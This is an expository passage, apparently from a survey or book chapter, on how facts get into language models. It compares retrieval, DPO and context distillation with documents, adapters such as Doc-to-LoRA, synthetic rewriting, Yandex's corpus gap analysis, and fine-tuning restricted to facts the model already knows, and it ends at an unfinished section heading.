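Yeo and colleagues built their method around such a comparison. They took 1,000 Wikipedia articles, 100 on each of ten topics such as astronomy, medicine and actors. They used GPT-3.5 to write questions about the articles, and 5,780 questions remained after they removed duplicates. The models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and two versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion). All three had been trained only to predict text, so the researchers first fine-tuned them to answer questions. A third of the fine-tuning examples included the relevant passage, which taught the models to use a passage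 when given one.

Each model then answered every question ten times with the passage in its input and ten times without it. It also gave one reference answer, y*, with the passage, choosing the most probable token at each step. A small judging model estimated C, the probability that two answers contradict each other. From this the researchers calculated two averages:

S_L = average of C(y*, y) over the ten answers written with the passage

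S_K = average of C(y*, y) over the ten answers written without it

The filter kept a question only if S_L was below 0.5 and S_K was above 0.5. A low S_L means that the model's answers are consistent when it is given the passage, so the reference answer is probably sound. A high S_K means that the model's answers from memory contradict its answers with the passage.

For one question, the 7-billion-parameter model had to name the lead single from Fiona Apple's album *Fetch the Bolt Cutters* that won a Grammy in 2021. With the passage, it correctly answered "Shameika". Without the passage, it answered "Criminal", a real Apple song from the 1990s, and added that the lyrics were about being arrested and charged with a crime. If it had answered "Criminal" all ten times, Ferdinan and colleagues' score would be close to 0 and their method would count the fact as known, whereas S_K would be close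 to 1. Comparison with a document therefore catches consistent errors that measuring inconsistency alone misses, provided that someone has the right document.

For each remaining question, the researchers paired the reference answer with whichever document-free answer contradicted it most, and trained the model with DPO to prefer the reference. The input during this training is the question alone. The model is therefore learning to answer without the passage as it would with it, which is a form of context distillation. The loss that training reduces is

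loss = −ln σ(β(δ_c − δ_r))

Here δ_c is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability under the model to its probability under a frozen copy of the model, and δ_r is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which controls how far the model may move from the copy, was 0.3. At the start both δs are zero and the loss is 0.69. If "Shameika" becomes twice as probable and "Criminal" half as probable, the loss falls to 0.51. The loss depends only on the difference between the δs, so training can also reduce it by making "Criminal" less likely, without teaching the model the right title.

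GPT-4 compared each model's answers after DPO with its answers before. The 200 test questions came from articles outside the training set, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. GPT-4 made each comparison twice, and differing verdicts counted as a tie. The table gives wins and losses as percentages, along with average accuracy on five general benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and truthfulness.

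| | TinyLlama 1.1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept, of 5,780 | 4,172 | 2,379 | 2,234 |
| Wins / losses, trained with documents | 54.0 / 16.0 | 40.4 / 9.9 | 36.9 / 12.0 |
| Wins / losses, trained without documents | 35.2 / 22.8 | 25.4 / 22.8 | 27.5 / 28.5 |
| General benchmarks before DPO | 41.9% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| General benchmarks after DPO, filtered questions | 42.1% | 53.3% | 56.6% |
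| General benchmarks after DPO, all questions | 39.9% | 50.9% | 54.9% |

In the version without documents, the researchers trained each model to prefer its most consistent answer from memory over its least consistent one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, wins exceeded losses by 2.6 points, or about five questions out of 200, compared with 30.5 points with documents. The largest model lost slightly more often than it won. This fits the Phi-3-mini result. Rewarding consistency does little to make the larger models more truthful, and most of the improvement comes from the documents.

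Answers from a stronger model's memory were a less dependable substitute for answers based on the text. When GPT-3.5 supplied the preferred answers without seeing the passages, the two Llama models won more often than when trained on their own document-based answers, but they also lost more often. Yeo and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's factual errors were partly responsible.

Win rates are relative, so they don't measure how many answers were correct. A response can win by containing two false claims instead of three. The models' pretraining also probably included these Wikipedia articles, so the method may have improved their recall of old facts more than it taught them new ones. Yeo and colleagues suggest trying it on private medical or financial documents, which would be a better test of learning.

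### Whether to leave out known facts

The benchmark results support the advice to leave known facts out of the training data. Training on all 5,780 questions lowered the models' scores on the general tests by between 1.5 and 2.2 points, while training on the filtered questions did not lower them. Longer training does not explain the difference, because every run processed the same number of examples, 300 batches of 32. To reach that number, the 7-billion-parameter model went through its filtered set about four times.

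Filtering also improved results on the 200 test questions for the two smaller models. It didn't for the largest model at the standard S_K threshold, but raising it narrowed the difference. At 0.8, the 7-billion-parameter model had only 1,053 questions left to train on, and win rates generally went up, so a few hundred clear gaps in knowledge may be more useful for training than thousands of doubtful ones.

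Yeo and colleagues tested 200 questions that the models could already answer. Their most surprising result was that the models trained on everything lost more often than those trained on filtered data, even though they had been trained on those questions. This is probably because DPO always treats one answer in a pair as worse, so training pushes that answer down even when both are acceptable.

Their example of a known fact is the film Will Smith made with his son in 2013. Both answers correctly name *After Earth*, so the filter removed the question. But critics panned the film, according to the passage, while the answer from memory gives it "mixed reviews". A two-part question can therefore pass as known when the model gets only one part right.

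So the experiment supports a narrower claim than the original argument makes. Preference training on known facts did harm, at least in these models. Ordinary fine-tuning might behave differently because it has no rejected answer to make less likely. The expected saving in computation is also less clear, because each model had to write 21 answers to each of 5,780 questions, about 121,000 in total, before training began. Using five samples of each kind instead of ten worked nearly as well and would roughly halve the number of answers.

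Training on a model's own output carries a further risk. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models more likely to pick out false claims from their own earlier reasoning.

### Filling gaps with new documents

In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models often fail on their own fine-tuning examples. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% remained unlearned after training had converged. One cause they identified was that the original model lacked the facts an example relied on.

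To find those facts, they broke the failed examples into simple statements with a subject, relation and object, and asked the original model about each one ten times. A fact was "blind knowledge" if the model got it right fewer than two times and also failed a stricter check on its most confident answers. Because they compared the answers with known correct ones, a consistent mistake also counted as a gap. They then collected about 20 documents for each unknown person or thing from Wikidata, Google Search and an OpenAI model. These documents made up a fifth of the text for continued pretraining, and the rest was general text to limit forgetting. Finally, they repeated the original fine-tuning.

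Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9.4–14.1%, whereas fine-tuning for longer barely helped. Longer fine-tuning is a fairly weak baseline, since it adds no new information. Continued pretraining on the same amount of randomly chosen medical text would be a stronger one. When the researchers used the same procedure where a model was confident of a wrong answer, the gains were only 1.6–2.8 points. The tests were different, but correcting a false belief may be harder than filling a gap.

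Sometimes a model lacks background knowledge rather than the specific fact a question asks for. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, on topics that readers of its target documents would be expected to know already. The model answered 44% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and 55% after training on synthetic textbooks about those topics. Adding this background knowledge helped the model learn from the target documents, particularly when a question required inference. But when the total amount of text was held equal, adding background knowledge was not consistently better than adding paraphrases of the target documents.

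### Yandex's search for gaps in its training text

Yandex applied the idea to pretraining by trying to identify documents missing from the model's training data. Its engineers cite evidence that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and may hallucinate more as a result, so they preferred to add facts earlier.

In an initial comparison, a small model with search did much better on short factual questions than a larger model without it, which meant that the answers were available online. The same comparison can show which models have gaps worth filling. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about fusion energy. Access to the literature raised the mean score of Gemma 4, a smaller open model, from 34.7 to 48.5, but did little for GPT-5.4.

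If a model scores better with search, the useful documents may have been missing from its training text, or the model may have failed to learn from them. To find out which, Yandex's engineers collected the web pages that helped answer the questions, confirmed in trial runs that training on these pages raised scores, and looked for them in their corpus. Only 35% were in the final training text. Another 24% were in the raw collection, but the quality filters had removed them. The remaining 41% had never been collected.

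The engineers used those pages only for diagnosis, because adding them to the corpus would have meant training for the test. They repaired the process that had lost the pages by doubling the size of the raw collection and building new filters. A classifier with 8 billion parameters found valuable pages that a smaller one had rejected, but running it on the whole collection would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. They put filters that needed less compute in front of it, so that it had to process only about 5% of the collection. The combined system kept roughly 95% of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the compute.

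Including a page in the corpus still did not guarantee that the model would learn it. In short trials on encyclopedia pages, training on a mixture of the original text, rewritten versions and question-answer pairs scored 6.9 points higher than repeating the original text alone. This advantage did not appear in the first long training runs. The engineers think that each useful fact had become too rare in the much larger corpus, so they rewrote about 30% of the factual web pages. Rewriting can also lose facts. *AFCS* found that generated text often leaves out minor figures, table entries and exact dates, and reports better results from generating text one fact at a time.

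A comparison suggests that the work on the corpus helped. Yandex trained two models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, with the same design and settings but different training text. The new corpus raised accuracy from 51% to 56% on the demanding Russian factual questions and from 38% to 45% on law. It also contained other improvements, so not all of the gain came from filling gaps in knowledge.

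The gaps can be quite specific. In law, for example, when the model was given the number of an article in a Russian statute, it reproduced the text correctly only 6% of the time. The legal pages in the corpus were skewed towards criminal and international law, while users more often asked practical questions, for instance about administrative law. The engineers added the legal codes themselves and questions and answers generated from legal documents, and removed laws no longer in force. In a small trial, this raised the law score by 5 points.

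None of this led Yandex to give up retrieval. It still relies on search for rare facts and for information that changes quickly.

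## How retrieved text is turned into model weights

Yandex keeps search and training separate, but a retrieved passage can also be used for training. In context distillation, the teacher is a model with the passage in its input, and the student is the same model without it. Training adjusts the student until it answers as the teacher does. Yeo and colleagues did this with pairs of better and worse answers, but most versions compare the teacher's and student's predictions word by word, which lets us say precisely what training copies from retrieval.

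### What the student copies

Let x be a question, c a passage and y a possible answer. Training looks for the weights, θ, that minimise

KL(p(y|c, x) || p_θ(y|x))

where p(y|c, x) is the teacher's prediction with the passage in its input and p_θ(y|x) is the student's prediction from the question alone. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, regard a passage as internalised when the student behaves as if the passage were still in its input. The teacher is normally a frozen copy of the student, so the method needs no stronger model. The teacher's only advantage is the passage.

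Take the earlier question about Fiona Apple's Grammy-winning single. Suppose the teacher gives "Shameika" a probability of 0.9 and "Criminal" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Training raises the student's score for "Shameika" in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, which is 0.7, and lowers its score for "Criminal" just as hard. By the time the student gives 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is 0.3 and the divergence about 0.23. At 0.9 and 0.1 there is nothing left to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning on the word "Shameika" would keep pushing towards a probability of 1, whereas the distilled student inherits the teacher's remaining doubt.

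The retrieval formula of Lewis and colleagues averages the model's answer probabilities over several passages, weighting each passage by its search probability. If training draws passages in proportion to those search probabilities, the student with the lowest average divergence assigns each answer exactly that averaged probability. In the Thierry Henry example, the retrieval system gave "1977" an overall probability of 0.70, so an ideal student would also give it 0.70, from the question alone. This works only if training covers that question, or one similar enough to carry over, and the student has enough capacity to fit the target.

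### Learning where the passage changes the prediction

If a model already knows a fact, it predicts much the same thing with and without the passage, so the divergence is small and training changes little. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) start from this observation in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. Training on the divergence is a version of training only on unknown facts, but it adjusts how much the model learns from each word instead of keeping or dropping a whole question.

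Known facts should also do less harm in context distillation than in Yeo and colleagues' preference training, because distillation doesn't train the model to make a rejected answer less likely. They still use computation, since both models have to process the text before the training program can detect that their predictions match.

The divergence measures how much a passage changes the prediction, not how wrong the student was. A passage may only change the phrasing, say from "1977" to "17 August 1977", and training then adjusts the student's style. If the passage is false, the student learns the falsehood. If teacher and student share a mistake that the passage doesn't address, training doesn't correct it.

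In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured where in an answer the teacher's and student's predictions differ. In one task, the student had to learn an invented company's internal memo. When a question concerns the marketing team, the teacher soon mentions the team's leadership, which the memo describes, while the student continues with a generic description. Once the answer has become generic, the memo has little effect on the next word, and the teacher's predictions mostly match the student's. On chemistry questions, the average divergence was 17 times lower after the 512th token than at the fifth to eighth tokens.

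The practice answers can be written by the teacher or the student. The teacher's answers stay close to the memo and give the student more to learn, but they differ from what the student would write on its own. The researchers let the student write and had the teacher supply the next token wherever their predictions differed by more than a set amount. On the memo, the teacher supplied up to 43% of tokens early in training but only 1–5% by the end, as the two models' predictions grew closer. Across the memo, Wikipedia articles about recent disasters and the chemistry questions, this method's accuracy was within 1.4 points of that from training on answers the student wrote alone, and it used 38–69% fewer training tokens.

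### DiSC: learning from split documents

The objective needs a question for each passage, which raw documents don't provide. A common solution is to have a model write the questions, as in prompt distillation. Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), a method from Padmanabhan and colleagues, doesn't use questions. It picks several sentences from each document. The teacher predicts each sentence with all the preceding text in its input, the student predicts it without that text, and training reduces the divergence between their predictions.

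Suppose a news story opens by reporting that Ines Duarte won the election in Harlow Bay, and later includes the sentence "The new mayor of Harlow Bay, Ines Duarte, takes office in May." After the words "The new mayor of Harlow Bay", the teacher can predict the name from the opening but the student can't, so training makes the student more likely to predict it. The method takes little compute because each model has to process a document only once to cover all the chosen sentences.

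The objective also limits what the student can learn. When a sentence states a fact for the first time, the fact isn't in the teacher's context yet either, so the student can't learn it from that sentence. The student can learn it only if later text in the document repeats or implies it. Even then, a later sentence that begins "She takes office in May" helps little, because the student can't identify "she" without the earlier text.

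The researchers trained models on 5,000 synthetic news stories about changes in the world, then tested them on the stories with 500 multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.5% before training, partly because the wrong options include outdated facts. It still answered fewer than half the questions correctly after training, scoring 44.2% with DiSC and 40.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. DiSC also caused less forgetting of other skills. The 3-billion-parameter version scored higher after fine-tuning (44.6%) than after DiSC (42.3%), but models learned more from DiSC in six of eight combinations of model and topic.

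### ResMem: a correction added to a frozen model

DiSC changes the model's own weights. ResMem, the method in *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026), leaves them unchanged and trains a separate network, called a memory, to correct the model's predictions. A language model scores every possible next token and then converts the scores into probabilities. The memory takes the model's internal state as input and adds a number to each score.

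The frozen model serves as the teacher. A keyword search finds passages related to a stretch of Wikipedia text, and the model predicts that text with the passages in its context. The system records the model's 64 most probable tokens at each position. The memory then learns additions that bring the model's predictions without the passages closer to those records and to the actual next token. Where the sum already matches the target, the memory gets no update, so its capacity goes mainly to what the passages and the text add rather than to duplicating what the model can already predict. After training, the system answers without searching.

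Han and colleagues attached a 1.5-billion-parameter memory to Mistral-7B, trained the memory on English Wikipedia and tested the combined model on 38,627 questions from five datasets. Mean F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 32.83 to 34.48. The gain is small for an addition about a fifth the size of the model.

A memory can fix wrong answers or break right ones, and the average combines both effects. ResMem fixed 704 answers and broke 381, while MLP Memory, an earlier design, fixed 633 and broke 482. MLP Memory trains its memory alone to imitate a search for similar stretches of text, and combines it with the model only afterwards. Part of the difference comes from how certain the training targets are, because a memory trained on very certain targets can easily override a correct answer. MLP Memory's targets gave one token at least 95% of the probability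 at 87% of positions, compared with 24% for the teacher that reads passages and 22% for the frozen model.

ResMem also reduces the risk by multiplying the memory's additions by 0.3. If the memory had fitted its targets perfectly, and the model gave one word 4 times the probability of another, the additions would reverse that order only if the target gave the second word more than about 25 times the probability of the first.

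When the researchers gave both kinds of memory the same teacher in a smaller experiment, most of ResMem's advantage disappeared. It led by 0.12 points of F1, and the confidence interval included zero. It preserved 96.1% of the model's right answers, compared with 94.1% for the memory trained alone, but repaired only 1.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 2.3%. Training through the sum seems mainly to protect what the model can already do, and any extra facts have to come from the teacher.

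### Doc-to-LoRA: writing an adapter in one pass

The methods described so far need a new training run when someone adds documents. Charakorn and colleagues do most of the training in advance by training a second network to produce a LoRA adapter, the small add-on described earlier, from a document. The language model processes the document once, and the second network turns the resulting internal states into an adapter. With the adapter attached, the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

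The training objective is the same divergence between a teacher given the document and a student without it, but averaged over a very large number of documents and questions. Training updates only the 309-million-parameter network that writes the adapters. For a long document, the system writes an adapter for each chunk and joins them, so the combined adapter's rank grows with the document's length.

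On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, Doc-to-LoRA with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 82.5% of the score that the same model achieved with the passage in its input. It produced the adapter in less than a second. Ordinary context distillation took about 40 seconds per passage when it trained on the test question itself, and more than 100 seconds when a model first had to generate questions.

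The SQuAD result is probably inflated, because the training data included SQuAD's training questions. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained Doc-to-LoRA for a different model, Qwen3-4B, using questions about general web pages, and compared it with CLIK, their own adapter-writing network. They told the model to output only the answer. The table gives F1 scores on SQuAD, on DROP, which requires calculations from a passage, and on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts.

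| | SQuAD | DROP | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the input | 71.1 | 37.1 | 65.2 |
| CLIK adapter | 46.3 | 14.3 | 28.7 |
| Retrained Doc-to-LoRA adapter | 29.6 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| No text | 15.1 | 7.6 | 20.7 |

Doc-to-LoRA's scores are low partly because it wrote long answers despite the instruction, and F1 penalises every extra word. On SQuAD its answers contained 79% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 82% for CLIK and 90% with the text in the input. The 79% overstates what the adapter stored, because longer answers have more chances to include the right word. However these figures are read, a model does better with the text than with an adapter made from it, and the gap is especially large on HotpotQA.

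### Why one wording isn't enough

In Charakorn and colleagues' tests of ordinary distillation, what a student could retrieve from its weights depended on the questions it had practised on, even when the passage was the same. On 100 SQuAD examples, a student that practised on 20 generated questions per passage reached 51% of the score achieved with the passage in the input. With 100 questions it reached 65%, but this took more than ten minutes per passage. A student that practised on the test question itself reached 99%. Doc-to-LoRA scored 87% on the same sample, probably because its network had learned from questions about a huge number of other documents.

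Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had shown a similar effect for ordinary text in 2023, in a series called *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models on biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared in a single wording, a model could reproduce the text but mostly failed to answer questions about it, even after practising on questions about other people in the set. It did much better when each biography came in several wordings with the sentences in different orders. One explanation is that a model trained on a fixed text learns to predict a birthplace from the sentence that always precedes it, rather than from the person's name. A question doesn't contain that sentence, so the model fails to recall the birthplace.

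This finding is the basis for the other main way to turn text into weights, which is to generate many new texts from a document and continue pretraining on them. Unlike distillation, this method doesn't use a teacher's probabilities, and the variety in its training data comes from the generated texts rather than from questions.

Active Reading, which Meta researchers introduced in 2025, has the model generate its own ways to study each document. Wang and colleagues list paraphrasing, linking facts to other knowledge, recalling facts from memory and drawing analogies. They object that methods of this kind still leave the selection of facts to the generating model, so table entries and exact dates get lost.

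Their own method, AFCS, picks the facts before generating text. A model extracts single statements from an article, using separate instructions for prose, lists, tables and passages full of numbers. It then checks each statement against the source and writes about it in four formats: summaries, rewrites, continuations of a passage, and questions with the fact as the answer. The researchers extracted 313 million facts from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles and generated 142 million texts. In a sample of source facts, 85% appeared in the AFCS text, compared with 73% for WRAP, an earlier method that rewrites whole passages in several styles.

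The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. The table gives accuracy without retrieval.

| Training text | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.06% | 3.63% |
| WRAP | 25.74% | 3.99% |
| Several questions per fact, half the facts | 24.84% | 4.77% |
| One question per fact | 25.72% | 4.90% |
| Several questions per fact | 27.03% | 5.32% |
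| AFCS, all four formats | 29.80% | 5.63% |

The number of facts covered and the variety of ways each is presented both seem to matter. Leaving out half the facts lowered scores more than cutting each fact to one question did, and adding the other formats to the questions raised the PopQA score by a further 2.8 points. A 32-billion-parameter model improved more, from 29.2% to 37.2% on PopQA and from 5.9% to 9.1% on SimpleQA.

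The smaller model's gains came from less popular subjects. For those with 100 to 1,000 page views a month, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 20.6%, while for those with more than 10,000 it fell from 50.6% to 49.9%. Retrieval also helps most with obscure facts, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods. The SimpleQA accuracy of 5.6% is far below the 33.9% that Fang and colleagues' similar-sized model reached by searching its own training text, although the test conditions may have differed.

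Some of the facts may be in the weights even though the model usually fails to state them. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the AFCS model answered 6.2% of questions correctly on its first attempt and 37.5% correctly in at least one of 64 attempts. Lucky guesses explain part of the increase, since the model without the extra training also rose, from 4.0% to 29.6%.

In *WRAP++*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make facts easier for a model to recall by connecting documents. They used links between Wikipedia pages to find related pairs, then generated questions that require both pages. For instance, the pages on the film composers Hans Zimmer and Ludwig Göransson are connected through *Tenet*, which Göransson scored after Zimmer turned it down to write the music for *Dune*. EntiGraph, an older method, also generates text about pairs, but these are pairs of entities within a single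 document.

Zhou and colleagues measured the share of SimpleQA questions that a model answered correctly at least once in 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.8% before training on about 8 billion tokens of these joint questions and 45.1% afterward. Training on the linked pages side by side, without questions, gave 35.4%. Joint questions about random pairs of pages did nearly as well as those about linked pairs, at 43.5%, so the questions contributed much more than the choice of pairs.

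Putting the source pages in front of the questions during training lowered the score to 38.9%. The researchers suspect that the model learned to copy answers from the pages instead of recalling them. This would also explain why context distillation has to withhold the passage from the student, since a model that can read the answer during training can produce it without storing it.

### Gains that disappeared at larger scale

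Most of these results come from fairly short training runs on narrow collections of text. Yandex's engineers tried rewording because of Allen-Zhu and Li's work, but their early gains did not appear in the first long runs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives examples of the rewordings they tried on a short passage about Peter the Great founding Saint Petersburg in 1703. One version is narrated by a riverboat guide, and another imitates a medieval chronicle. A third calls Saint Petersburg "the gray city" and states the facts using that name.

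The mix of texts made a large difference in the short trials. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the score was 59.5% after training on repeated original pages, 59.6% after training on question-answer pairs alone, and 61.8% after training on rewrites alone. Combining rewrites with the originals gave 64.1%, and the best mixture also included question-answer pairs. The original wording evidently taught the model something that the generated versions left out.

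Several kinds of rewording no longer gave a statistically significant benefit when the engineers combined them, used the intended training settings or moved to a larger scale. The engineers kept the rewrites that changed context or style, and the question-answer pairs. More passes over the data didn't fix this mixture's poor results in the long runs. Rewording a wider range of web pages raised the score on their hard Russian questions by about 3 points, but only a short run tested this.

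If the engineers are right that each fact had become too rare, results from small experiments may not hold at larger scales. Ten rewordings of a fact can make up a noticeable share of the training data in a short run on a few thousand useful pages, but only a negligible share of a corpus of trillions of tokens. A method that works on a company's manuals may therefore fail to fill gaps across general knowledge, at least without much more generated text.

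Generated questions can also teach unwanted habits. Many of Yandex's generated answers about people's ages also included a birth date, and the engineers warn that a model may learn to treat the date as a required part of the answer. In another case, the training data paired an ambiguous Russian question about crows and eggs with an answer about the number of eggs. After training, the model gave the number of eggs when asked how long incubation takes. So when training data words a fact in varied ways, each answer still has to match its question.

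### Where the likeness to retrieval ends

A retrieval system finds a passage for the question and gives it to the model to read. Context distillation trains a student model to answer as if it had read a passage, but it doesn't reproduce the search, and it covers only passages that someone chose in advance. If a user asks about a detail that no practice question covered, the student has to rely on whatever it happened to learn, while a retrieval system can search the document for that detail.

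A system that stores every document as its own adapter still has to find the right adapter for each question. Parametric RAG does this by retrieving documents stored as adapters. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that their adapters bias the model towards treating every question as if it were about the document, so leaving the wrong adapter attached could cause problems.

Training also doesn't preserve which source a fact came from. Suppose one passage names a country's former president and a newer passage names the successor. The ideal student divides its probability between the two names, and the user can't tell from its answer that one is out of date. With retrieval, the user can open both passages and compare the dates.

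An index also differs from a model's weights in capacity, because it grows whenever someone adds a document, while the weights have a fixed size. CLIK's adapter takes up 40.5 MiB however long the document is, and the researchers cut documents off at 2,048 tokens in training. English text of that length is about 10 kilobytes, so the adapter is roughly 4,000 times as large as the text and still loses detail. A version with a 2.8 MiB adapter lost only 2 points of F1 on SQuAD but nearly 5 on HotpotQA. ResMem's task is harder because its memory has to hold as much as it can of the whole English Wikipedia.

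Add-ons keep some of retrieval's practical advantages. An organisation can delete the adapter for a withdrawn document much as it would delete the document from an index, and setting ResMem's correction to zero restores the original model exactly. Doc-to-LoRA can also take in a revised document in under a second. DiSC and AFCS instead mix the new facts into the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

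## The case for training only on what a model already knows

Retrieval and knowledge injection both try to supply missing facts. Some researchers would instead leave those facts out of fine-tuning altogether. Supervised fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so it is a poor way to teach facts. It is much better at teaching a model when to answer, how much detail to give and how confident to sound.

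Becker and colleagues point out that each fine-tuning example teaches a model both a way of answering and particular facts. In one of their examples, an adult groundhog eats up to a pound of vegetation a day. If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the example trains it to report facts it has learned. Otherwise the model can't tell the figure from an invented one, and by imitating the answer it learns to supply a plausible figure whenever a question seems to need one. Even a true example can therefore train a model to guess. Several experiments have found that fine-tuning on new facts increases hallucination.

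Becker and colleagues don't object to adding knowledge as such. They consider retrieval and continued pretraining better suited to it.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests also encourage guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than a refusal, so developers who tune their models to score well get models that guess.

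That is how o4-mini scored higher than the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini on plain accuracy, despite getting nearly three times as many SimpleQA questions wrong.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that more hallucination tests will help while the main ones reward guessing. They propose changing the main tests so that each question states how sure the model should be before it answers. If that threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability c of being right can then expect

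c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when c is above t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline. Because the question states the threshold, a single model can adjust its caution and do well at all of them.

Search doesn't remove the incentive. When it finds nothing useful, a test that counts only right answers still rewards a guess.

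### Checking what the base model can recall

Keeping fine-tuning within a model's knowledge requires finding out what the model knows. Becker and colleagues' main method, Recall Rewrite, does this one claim at a time. They applied it to 3,468 human-written examples and the base version of Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained.

A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, first splits each human-written answer into single claims. About 62% of the 64,301 claims required factual knowledge, and the method keeps the others, such as opinions. For each factual claim, GPT-5-mini writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. GPT-5-mini then judges whether each of the ten answers implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A claim counts as known if it meets two conditions:

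- at least two of the five questions drew an answer that implies the claim
- no more than two questions drew an answer that contradicts it.

The first condition guards against a question that gives its own answer away. The second allows for vague questions that have several correct answers.

Finally, GPT-5-mini rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it replaces the answer with a refusal. For Qwen, 79% of the factual claims passed, and 302 examples became refusals.

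One human answer gives dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. All ten times, the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the rewritten answer leaves the figure out. In another case, the base model attributed a Beatles lyric to U2 all ten times, and a refusal replaced the whole answer. Recall Rewrite catches these repeated errors because it compares the model's answers with the human-written claim, much as Yeo and colleagues compared answers with a document.

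The method also removes facts that the model mostly knows. For example, it removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but one answer to each of three questions named the wrong city, and the rule allows only two contradictions. The rewriting step also makes mistakes. It replaced the answer to a logic puzzle about pizza with a refusal, even though every claim had passed.

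The GPT-5-mini calls cost $44, or about 1.3 cents per example. At that rate a million examples would cost about $13,000, plus the cost of running the base model. Becker and colleagues want a cheaper method for large datasets, though a big developer could probably afford this one.

### Other ways to choose the training answers

A simpler approach is to let the model write its own training answers, on the assumption that it will mostly write what it knows. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao et al., 2024) did this for prompts that call for facts and kept the human-written answers for the rest.

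The idea came from a surprising result with Llama 2 7B. When the model wrote biographies with retrieval, 55% of its claims were correct, compared with 39% without it. Yet training the model on the biographies written with retrieval made it less accurate (36%) than training it on those written without (38%). Preference training that ranked the retrieval-based biographies above the others lowered accuracy to 24%. Yeo and colleagues had more success with similar preference training on a model of the same size, but they used answers to single questions instead of whole biographies and measured win rates, not the share of correct claims.

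FLAME's fine-tuning step raised the share of correct claims in biographies written by Llama 2 70B from 44.7% to 49.5%. Becker and colleagues found no such gain with Qwen 3 4B, a much smaller model. A small model's own answers probably contain more errors, and training on those answers reinforces the errors.

*Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNIT, which starts from the human answer and uses the probabilities the model gives to words to estimate its uncertainty about each claim. Becker and colleagues tested a version that cuts the uncertain claims. They also tried a second method of their own, Evidence Rewrite, in which the base model writes an answer and then a longer version of it, and GPT-4o-mini removes any claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

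The table shows how Qwen 3 4B did on 500 biographies after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT, uncertain claims cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims, but UNIT's result may be more impressive. The counts imply that UNIT cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 6,100 and lost almost no supported ones. Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims to about 2,000 but lost half of the supported ones. On WildHalu, a set of 500 more varied subjects, the UNIT model made slightly more supported claims than the ordinary model, and 81.2% of its claims were supported, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary model.

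Recall Rewrite's lead also depends on how many refusals its training data contains. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals from 302 to 100, the model refused only 66 biographies and the supported share fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's.

Wu and colleagues found that cutting uncertain claims made answers more truthful but less helpful. They prefer a version of UNIT that keeps the full answer and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. This list was a poor guide to errors. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false claims it flagged and the share of true claims it left unflagged, was between 50% and 55%, while random flagging would score 50%. Even with the best cut-off, their uncertainty measure reached only about 62%.

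### What the cautious model gained and lost

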